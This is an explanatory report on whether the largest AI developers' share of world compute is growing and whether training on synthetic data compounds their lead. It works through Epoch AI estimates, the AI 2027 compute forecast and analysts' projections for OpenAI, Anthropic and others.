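# Will the compute lead of the largest AI developers keep growing, and does synthetic data compound it?

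## What is being claimed about compute and synthetic data?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, to build and run their models. They get it from specialised chips in data centres. A few American companies use a large part of the world's supply, and five of them probably had more compute than any other AI developer in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). People in the field call these the leading or frontier developers.

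The claim has two steps. The first is that the largest AI developers' compute is growing faster than the world's, so they use a rising share of all AI chips. The second is that a developer with spare chips can run its current model to produce training data, known as synthetic data, and then train its next model on it. If the next model is better and produces better data in turn, the developer's lead compounds.

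Either step could hold without the other. Chips could keep concentrating in a few companies even if synthetic data had little value, and synthetic data could be very valuable to everyone without favouring the company with the most chips. For synthetic data to compound a compute lead, extra chips must produce better data, not just more of it, and rivals must have no cheaper way to get data of the same quality.

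In *Compute Forecast*, an April 2025 supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) predicted that the largest developers' share of world compute would roughly triple by the end of 2027 and that they would use more of it to generate data. Dean called the forecast of chip distribution uncertain but informed, and the forecast of how companies would use their chips "a best guess not an informed forecast". The argument that this data would increase the lead came from commentary on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Willison (2025) reposted a January 2025 comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that much of the point of such a model is to generate training data for its successor.

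Much of the evidence for the first step comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025 and that Anthropic's was probably growing faster, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI did not know enough about Google DeepMind or Meta to measure their growth, so the first step rests mainly on two of the five companies.

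### Chips, training and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that contain a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Adjusting and using the weights both take an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can be done at the same time. AI chips do this parallel arithmetic far more efficiently than ordinary processors. Many are graphics processing units from the American company Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium.

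Training is the process that sets a model's weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Inference happens after training, when someone gives the model an input and it computes an output without changing its weights.

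Developers run inference for their own research as well as to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and development and the other half to serve its products. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Generating synthetic data counts as research and development even though it is inference. A developer that controls its chips can move them from serving customers to producing data, and the second step of the claim depends on its ability to do so.

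### Counting chips

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip widely used in 2023 and 2024. They multiply the number of chips by the chip's rated speed relative to the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100's speed at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

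The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. A single H100 chip would need about 1,600 years to do that many operations at its full rated speed, which chips don't reach in real training runs.

H100-equivalents (H100e) measure training capacity better than inference capacity. When a model produces text, the limit is often how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, and Dean switched to a unit based on memory speed for the inference part of the forecast. Two fleets with the same H100e figure may therefore serve customers or generate data at different rates.

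The world total depends on whether it counts chips sold or chips in operation. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips totaling roughly 20 million H100e, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e is therefore 9% of the total sold, or 11% to 15% of the total in operation.

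### Owning and using

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, largely from the big cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle) and from the specialist provider CoreWeave. A developer inside a large company, meanwhile, cannot count on using all of its parent's chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some five million H100 equivalents (H100e). But about half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest goes to other internal work such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Google DeepMind itself used 1.58 million H100e.

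AI developers rank differently by the compute they own than by the compute they use. Google owns far more than OpenAI, which owns very little, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind use amounts too similar to rank with confidence. Use is the better guide to what a developer can train, and a developer's compute share normally means the fraction of world compute it uses, whether or not it owns the chips. Some developers rent from competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models.

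### Synthetic data and distillation

Bengio and colleagues define synthetic data as artificially generated data, such as text or images, which developers sometimes use when good data from other sources is scarce. In the debate about compute, the term more broadly covers anything a model has written, rewritten or selected for training, including records of its own attempts at tasks.

Suppose a developer wants its next model to be better at programming. It gives the current model a problem and has it produce a hundred solutions. In reinforcement learning, each complete attempt is called a rollout. The developer runs automatic tests on every solution, discards those that fail, and uses the rest as training data. The tests are a verifier, meaning any check that can distinguish good output from bad. Other verifiers include programs that check mathematical proofs and, less reliably, models that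 grade answers.

Nearly all the compute goes into generating attempts, most of which are discarded. Dean guessed that for one of its models in 2024, OpenAI generated about sixteen tokens (fragments of text) for every one it kept. A developer with more chips can therefore make more attempts, or try harder problems on which success is rare.

In a related technique called distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a more powerful one, the teacher, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned smaller models on solutions written by its large reasoning model R1. In ordinary distillation the student is usually cheaper to run and somewhat weaker than the teacher, but the compounding claim requires a student that overtakes its teacher. Selection makes this conceivable, because the best of a hundred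 attempts can be much better than a typical one, and the student learns only from the best.

### Three meanings of advantage

People who say that a developer's compute advantage is growing may mean its share of the world total, its ratio to the nearest rival, or the absolute gap in chips between them. These can move in different directions. For example, suppose the world has 1,000 identical AI chips, of which company A uses 100 and its nearest rival, company B, uses 50. A year later the world has 3,000 chips, A uses 360 and B uses 240. A's share has risen from 10% to 12% and its lead over B has grown from 50 chips to 120, but its ratio to B has fallen from 2 to 1.5.

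| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of the world | 10% | 12% |
| A and B's share together | 15% | 20% |
| Ratio of A to B | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gap between A and B | 50 chips | 120 chips |

A and B have both grown faster than the world as a whole, so their lead over everyone else is widening. B has grown faster than A and is catching up in relative terms, even though A's lead over B in number of chips has more than doubled.

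Which measure matters depends on the question. The ratio is usually the right one for comparing how good two developers' models are likely to be. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a rough illustration in which a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each 20-point gain in this example takes ten times the spending, so a fixed number of extra chips makes less and less difference as both fleets grow. The gap is more useful for estimating how many more customers A can serve or how many more experiments it can run. The share shows how far the leaders have pulled away from everyone else, and how much room they have left to grow faster than the world total.

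Something close to the invented case happened in 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e over the year and Anthropic's from 209,000 to 1.19 million. The ratio fell from about 1.8 to 1.5 while the gap more than tripled. These estimates are rough, and reported spending on cloud compute shows a smaller fall in the ratio. OpenAI spent 2.7 times as much as Anthropic in 2024 and 2.4 times as much in 2025. Yet in April 2026 OpenAI told its investors in a memo that its build-up was "materially ahead and widening", as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. For 2025, the claim that the lead was widening holds only if the lead is measured as the gap rather than the ratio.

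### Persistence, compounding and lock-in

The size of a lead is separate from how it changes over time. Suppose A keeps exactly 1.5 times as many chips as B through several generations of models, and both use them equally well. A's lead may matter a great deal commercially, but it isn't growing.

A lead compounds when having it in one generation of models enlarges it in the next by more than the chips alone would explain. If A simply buys chips faster than B, its lead grows but doesn't compound in this sense. The natural measure of compounding is effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data used with it. If the chip ratio stays at 1.5, but A's larger supply of synthetic data makes each new generation of its models 10% more efficient to train, relative to B's, than the generation before, the ratio of effective compute after *n* generations is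 1.5 × 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 1.65 after one generation and 2.4 after five.

Synthetic data is only one possible source of compounding. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* describes a "flywheel" in which compute leads to better models, better models lead to more use and revenue, and revenue leads to more compute. This loop depends on customers and could work even if no developer trained on model-generated data, so a company's rising revenue is not evidence that its data is compounding.

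Lock-in, the strongest of the three conditions, means a lead so large or self-sustaining that rivals cannot realistically overtake it. Compounding does not always lead to lock-in. If the 10% gain in the example halves with every generation, the effective ratio levels off at about 1.8, and B could still catch up by renting more chips or finding a better method. Lock-in can also happen without compounding, for instance if one company held contracts for most of the chips that factories could make for years ahead.

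Amodei raised the possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. The passage is about the United States and China, and it assumes that export controls keep China from getting millions of chips. The leading American developers face no such barrier, and they rent chips from one another.

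## How much compute does each leading developer use now?

Epoch AI published its latest estimates covering all five leading developers in September 2026. They show how much compute each developer was using at the end of 2025. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024. Epoch AI thinks the true figure very probably lies within the 90% interval.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
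|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These figures measure the chips available to each developer, including any idle ones. DeepMind's median was slightly higher than OpenAI's at the end of 2024 and slightly lower a year later, and their intervals overlap widely. Anthropic's interval also overlaps OpenAI's, but Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had significantly less compute, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025.

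The five medians for 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is about 31% of all AI chips sold by then, or 38% of those in operation if installation takes three months. The medians for 2024 add up to about 1.5 million. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, the group's share of chips sold was roughly 22% a year earlier. So the leaders as a group seem to have gained on everyone else, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Epoch AI calls its 2024 allocation for DeepMind "a fairly unprincipled guess" and gives it an interval of 214,000 to 775,000 H100e.

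### From gigawatts to chips

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use. OpenAI has instead disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That 1.9 GW would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. To estimate the number of chips from the power, an analyst needs to know which types of chip OpenAI has and how much power each type draws.

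An H100 and its share of the server around it draw 1,275 watts. Networking and other computing equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. The GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws 2,090 watts but provides as much computing as 2.53 H100s, so it delivers about 75% more computing per watt than the H100.

OpenAI has not disclosed its mix of chips. It rents mostly Nvidia hardware and keeps it for several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matches what Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 148 Hopper-generation chips, such as the H100, for every 100 Blackwells.

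A group of 148 Hoppers and 100 Blackwells draws about 424 kilowatts and counts as 401 H100e (148 + 100 × 2.53). OpenAI's 1.9 GW could power about 4,480 such groups, or 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million. It also includes OpenAI's remaining A100s, older Nvidia chips that do less computing per watt, and repeats the calculation many times with different values for each uncertain input.

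| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 920 |

OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, while its computing power grew about fourfold because the newer chips are more efficient.

Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment. If they also cover cooling and the rest of the building, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Rounding adds a smaller error, but it matters for the early years, when 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

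OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that implies it was using about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e.

### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity over time, so the estimate for 2025 starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. Because OpenAI is a competitor, Epoch AI allows for a true figure between 1.0 and 1.9 GW. It also assumes that about half of Anthropic's power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt. The Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rents provide 977. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

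Outside observations of data centres support a number of this size. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably its only large user. An Amazon site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too. Anthropic also uses Nvidia and Google chips, which these figures don't include.

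No power figure is available for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute from reported spending. Anthropic's cloud bill was $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests that it was spending about $3.6 billion a year by the end of 2024. At an assumed price of $1.95 an hour, one H100e costs about $17,000 a year, so that spending would pay for 209,000 of them.

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest of the five because its parent company, SpaceX, now has to report to shareholders, and most of SpaceXAI's chips are in two large data centres near Memphis. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 Blackwells, or 278,000 H100e. Smaller sites and rented chips add about 61,000, for a total of 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000, from a model that includes a one-in-three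 chance that some of Colossus 2's next phase was already running.

### Why the Google and Meta figures are so uncertain

Analysts know fairly well how many chips Google and Meta own, but they know much less about how the companies divide those chips between their AI laboratories and other uses.

Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million of the roughly five million H100e Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. About half of that capacity serves Google's cloud business, and the other half is for internal use. DeepMind uses part of each half. The cloud half includes the chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, while the internal half includes search and advertising systems that have little to do with DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which averages to 46% of the total, or about 1.6 million H100e.

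Both percentages could easily be wrong. The model's range is 20% to 61% for the cloud half and 40% to 81% for the internal half. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of all Google's compute, which would leave very little for Google's other internal uses after accounting for Gemini's consumer products.

The same problem applies to Meta, which owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Much of that compute supports the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Some analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that these systems took 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI uses a median of about half, with a range from a third to four-fifths, and calls the result "vibe-sy".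 Counting either company's chips more accurately would do little to narrow these ranges.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies like these, which own the largest fleets of data centres, are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

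Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's, so the rise in the hyperscalers' share from 63% to 71% doesn't show that AI developers are using a larger share. The hyperscalers could be renting more chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, renting more to other customers, or using more to improve their own advertising systems. Adding the ownership and use figures together would count many chips twice.

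A leading developer can own little of the compute it uses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, according to the documents for its planned stock market listing (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its compute bill for the same six months was roughly $8.6 billion. Anthropic may come to own somewhat more, because it plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

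SpaceXAI is in the opposite position, since its parent owns most of the chips it uses.

### What has changed in 2026

The estimates for December 2025 are well out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with a capacity of 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is more than half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

SpaceX's fleet had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, nearly twice what it had in December. Another 280,000 were due to go to Google from October. Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e from Colossus 1, and Project Rainier in Indiana grew by about 200,000 in the first half of the year. Those two sites alone would have increased Anthropic's compute by about 40% in six months.

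Spending is the best guide to how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic each use in total in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. OpenAI may have raised that planned amount since. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI's spending plan up to 2030 grew by about 43% between February and July, although the later total may include more kinds of infrastructure.

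Anthropic's compute spending has risen even faster. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023 and reportedly around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports from the company's amended filing that it spent about $5.6 billion in the second quarter and $9.9 billion in the third. In November Epoch AI estimated that, over the longer term, Anthropic's compute spending had been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

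### The ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI still uses more compute than Anthropic, but its relative lead has been shrinking on every measure that covers more than one year.

| OpenAI's compute divided by Anthropic's | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chips (H100e), end of year | 1.8 | 1.5 | no estimate |
| Power capacity, end of year | no estimate | 1.4 | no estimate |
| Spending on compute, whole year | 2.7 | 2.4 | about 1.5 to 1.8 |

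The spending ratio for 2026 assumes that OpenAI spends the planned $50 billion. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill equals its third-quarter bill, Anthropic will have spent about $28 billion over the year, and the ratio will be 1.8. If the bill rises by about another $4 billion, as it did between the second and third quarters, the ratio will be about 1.5.

The chip ratio for 2024 is uncertain because the OpenAI figure is estimated from power and the Anthropic figure from spending. Estimating both from spending gives OpenAI 506,000 H100e and Anthropic 209,000, a ratio of 2.4. If these estimates are right, OpenAI's lead shrank much more in 2025 than the table shows.

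The estimates also depend on whose chips are counted. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. It includes the chips cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their customers, because Anthropic pays for those. Counting Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by as much as about 25%, which would raise the ratio for 2025 from 1.5 to 1.8. These chips matter less for synthetic data, since OpenAI probably couldn't switch them to research.

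While Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, both were gaining on the rest of the world. Together they used about 9% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2024 and about 15% a year later. Their share has probably kept rising in 2026, because their spending is growing three- and fourfold a year, while Epoch AI puts growth in the computing power of new chips worldwide at about 2.5-fold a year. The difference is wider when both are measured in dollars, since the hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by only about 70% a year.

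Spending is only a rough guide to how much compute a developer has, because developers pay very different prices. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If these are Blackwells, as they probably are, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. For the multi-year contracts Meta signed in 2025, Epoch AI assumes $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour. At those prices, Google's deal buys about a third as much compute per dollar as Meta's contracts.

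Anthropic's cloud spending probably understated its computing power relative to OpenAI's in 2025. Its cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, but it had about 68% as much computing power at the end of the year. One likely reason is that Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, and another is that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. In 2026, spending may instead overstate Anthropic's relative computing power. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute, some $5 billion worth, on short-term contracts that it said cost "significantly more" than its longer ones. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so Anthropic has probably caught up less in chips than in spending this year.

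## How fast is the leaders' compute projected to grow?

Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027, which runs to December 2027, projects that world AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and that the leading developer's share of it will grow 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 3.4-fold a year in the leading developer's compute. Two later projections, one from Epoch AI and one from the chip analyst Dylan Patel, use much the same calculation with newer numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

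### World supply in the AI 2027 forecast

Dean split the growth in the world's compute supply into better chips and more chips. Each year, a given area of silicon would do 1.35 times as much computing as the year before, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much silicon. Together, these would multiply supply by 2.23 a year, or roughly 2.25.

The figure for better chips continues a trend that Epoch AI measured, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, looked likely to be about six times as fast as the H100 but to use about 2.4 times as much silicon. Speed per unit of area would therefore rise about 2.5-fold in three years, which is close to 1.35-fold growth per year.

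Dean estimated how many more chips factories could make by looking for the bottleneck in production. In 2023, AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so silicon wafers seemed unlikely to run short before 2028. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects memory to the processor, were in shorter supply. Dean expected the capacity for both to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make, which gives growth in chip production of about 1.65-fold a year. After 2027, wafers would limit that growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

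| Year | Made during the year (H100e) | World total at year end (H100e) | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 4 million | |
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million | 2.1× |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million | 2.1× |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million | 2.2× |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million | 2.5× |

Growth is fastest in 2027 partly because Dean expected AI to be helping with chip design by then. The production forecast otherwise depends little on the AI 2027 scenario.

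### The leaders' share

Dean then projected how much of this supply each developer would use. The last column below is each developer's projected share multiplied by the world total of 100 million H100e.

| Developer | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | Compute, end of 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 20 million |
| Google (AI development only) | 6% | 16% | 16 million |
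| xAI | 2% | 12% | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 11 million |
| Meta (AI development only) | 4% | 6% | 6 million |
| All five | 21% | 65% | 65 million |

Dean expected Google and Meta to gain by raising the share of their chips devoted to advanced AI, from about 30% to 90% at Google and from about 30% to 80% at Meta. Both would gain even though they would own a slightly smaller share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic gain because their investors Microsoft and Amazon build data centres for them. The share used by smaller users falls from 23% to 11% in the rest of the United States, and from 18% to 11% outside the United States and China.

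The xAI figure doesn't fit the rest of the forecast. Dean expected xAI to use all the chips it owned and didn't mention it renting any, but he projected that it would own 9% of the world's compute and use 12%. If xAI's share were 9%, the five developers would have 62% between them.

Dean used OpenAI as the leader only for illustration, and wrote that the projection could apply to any of the top one to three companies. The forecast follows a single leader because Dean expected a lead in AI development to have "compounding effects" through revenue and automated research. Since the forecast assumes that leads compound, the projected rise in the leader's share is not separate evidence that they do.

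The forecast's best-known number is that the leading developer's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027. Dean reached it by multiplying tenfold growth in world compute, measured from March 2025, by a fourfold rise in the leader's share, from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20%. The number is right only if the count starts in December 2024, because three years at 3.4-fold a year gives 3.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 39. From March 2025, only 2.75 years remain, and the same growth rates give about 28-fold. Reaching 40-fold in that time would take 3.8-fold growth a year. Elsewhere in the forecast, Dean gives a range of 20- to 40-fold for the leading companies.

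Dean labels the production and distribution forecasts "informed" but calls the division of the leader's compute, including roughly a fifth for synthetic data, exploratory. Dean also labels the last two parts, on AI research agents and on costs and revenue, "informed", but describes both in the summary as far more conditional on the scenario's rapid progress.

### Epoch AI's illustration

In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through a simpler case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start out using 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after *n* years it is 20% × (4/3)<sup>*n*</sup>.

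| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year. It would pass 100% within another year, so the growth rates have to converge before then.

Epoch AI called this a "naïve illustration", and small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. The 20% starting share is the top of Epoch AI's range for the two companies at the end of 2025. If they started from 15%, the bottom of the range, they would reach 63% after five years. If their compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, a 20% share would rise to only 43% in five years. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year while theirs kept quadrupling, they would pass 80% in three years. Epoch AI warned that it had too little evidence to draw stable trend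 lines for either growth rate, and OpenAI's rate comes from only three year-end figures.

Dean's AI 2027 forecast gives OpenAI and Anthropic a combined share of 31% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's illustration, which starts from the end of 2025, gives a similar figure of 36%. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both extend recent growth and Dean gave feedback on Epoch AI's article.

### Patel's projection for 2028

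Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to reach a majority much sooner. In an August 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimated how much of each year's new compute capacity, measured mainly in gigawatts, goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. He put their share at about 30% in 2026 and, based on signed contracts, 40% to 50% in 2027. If the trend continues, he said, they will control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028.

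His figures for new capacity worldwide are 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. The table below adds them to a starting total of about 30 GW. That estimate comes from the compute forecast of Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario that builds on Dean's work. OpenAI and Anthropic start with 3.3 GW, based on OpenAI's figures for both companies.

| Year | New capacity worldwide | Part going to the two companies | Their total | World total | Their share |
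|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | | 3 GW | 30 GW | 11% |
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 12 GW | 60 GW | about 20% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 35 GW | 110 GW | 32% |
| 2028, if they take half | 70 GW | 50% | 70 GW | 180 GW | 39% |
| 2028, if they take three-quarters | 70 GW | 75% | 87 GW | 180 GW | 49% |

Patel's figures also imply that the two companies would have about a third of the world's capacity at the end of 2027. To reach half by the end of 2028, they would have to take about 79% of the capacity added that year.

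Patel answers that a gigawatt of new chips does far more computing than a gigawatt of old ones, and that the two companies' fleets would be newer than average. If each year's chips did 1.5 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's, OpenAI and Anthropic would still need about 61% of the capacity added in 2028, instead of 79%. However good the chips are, two companies that never take more than half of the new supply cannot end up with more than half of the total, unless they also take over chips that others already use.

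Patel's prediction for 2028 therefore depends on the two companies getting well over half of that year's new compute, and he is less sure of this than of the figures for 2026 and 2027. When his interviewer suggested that the two might have a combined 100 GW by the end of 2028, which would mean taking 70% to 80% of new supply, Patel said it "may be a little difficult" and called it a very aggressive goal. They would have to pay far more for compute than they do now, and regulation could reduce their ability to pay.

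### The companies' own targets

In the April 2026 memo to its investors, OpenAI said it was planning for 30 GW by 2030. It had already identified more than 8 GW, and a source told Kim that another 14 GW was in sight. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI also forecast in the memo that its capacity would reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year.

Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example of low double digits at the end of 2027. To get there from 1.9 GW in two years, OpenAI's capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, not much slower than the tripling of 2024 and 2025. Reaching 30 GW by the end of 2030 would then require growth of only about 1.4-fold a year. Europe 2031 projects that the world total will reach about 370 GW by 2031, with growth slowing to 1.25-fold a year by then, which implies roughly 300 GW in 2030. OpenAI's 30 GW would be about a tenth of that, up from about 6%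 at the end of 2025. Even if Anthropic also had 30 GW, the two together would have about a fifth of the world's capacity.

OpenAI's plans have grown since April, so the 30 GW figure may be out of date. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) described a 25% increase in its planned spending to 2030. If capacity rose by the same proportion, 30 GW would become 37.5 GW.

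Most of what is known about Anthropic's plans comes from its contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud service for up to 5 GW of new capacity. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, starting in 2027. Anthropic's compute deals from October 2025 to early September 2026 total at least 14.8 GW, on top of 1 or 2 GW secured earlier, and could cost $517 billion over about ten years, according to a count by the news site The Information that the Chinese journalist 龙 cites in *IPO前的军备竞赛* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029.

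Anthropic may not use all the capacity it has signed for, and grid connections, permits and shortages of parts can delay data centres. Some analysts still expect Anthropic to match OpenAI's target. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) totals the company's deals at more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, though it warns that the timing could be imprecise.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
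|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| End of 2026 | more than 5 GW (Patel) | 3 to 4 GW (OpenAI's estimate); more than 5 GW (Patel) |
| End of 2027 | about 12 GW (Epoch AI's example) | 7 to 8 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| 2030 | 30 GW (OpenAI's April target) | more than 30 GW (22V Research) |

OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and its estimates of Anthropic's compute now look low. Broadcom told analysts in September that Anthropic's demand would be 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research. If those figures are additions in each year, Anthropic will have more than 10 GW by the end of 2027, close to OpenAI's own target. If they are running totals, they still leave out what Anthropic rents from Amazon and others.

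OpenAI's and Anthropic's published plans for 2027 total about 22 GW (12 GW for OpenAI and about 10 GW for Anthropic), compared with 35 GW in the table of Patel's figures. Patel may know of contracts that aren't public. He also counts the capacity that Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models to its own customers.

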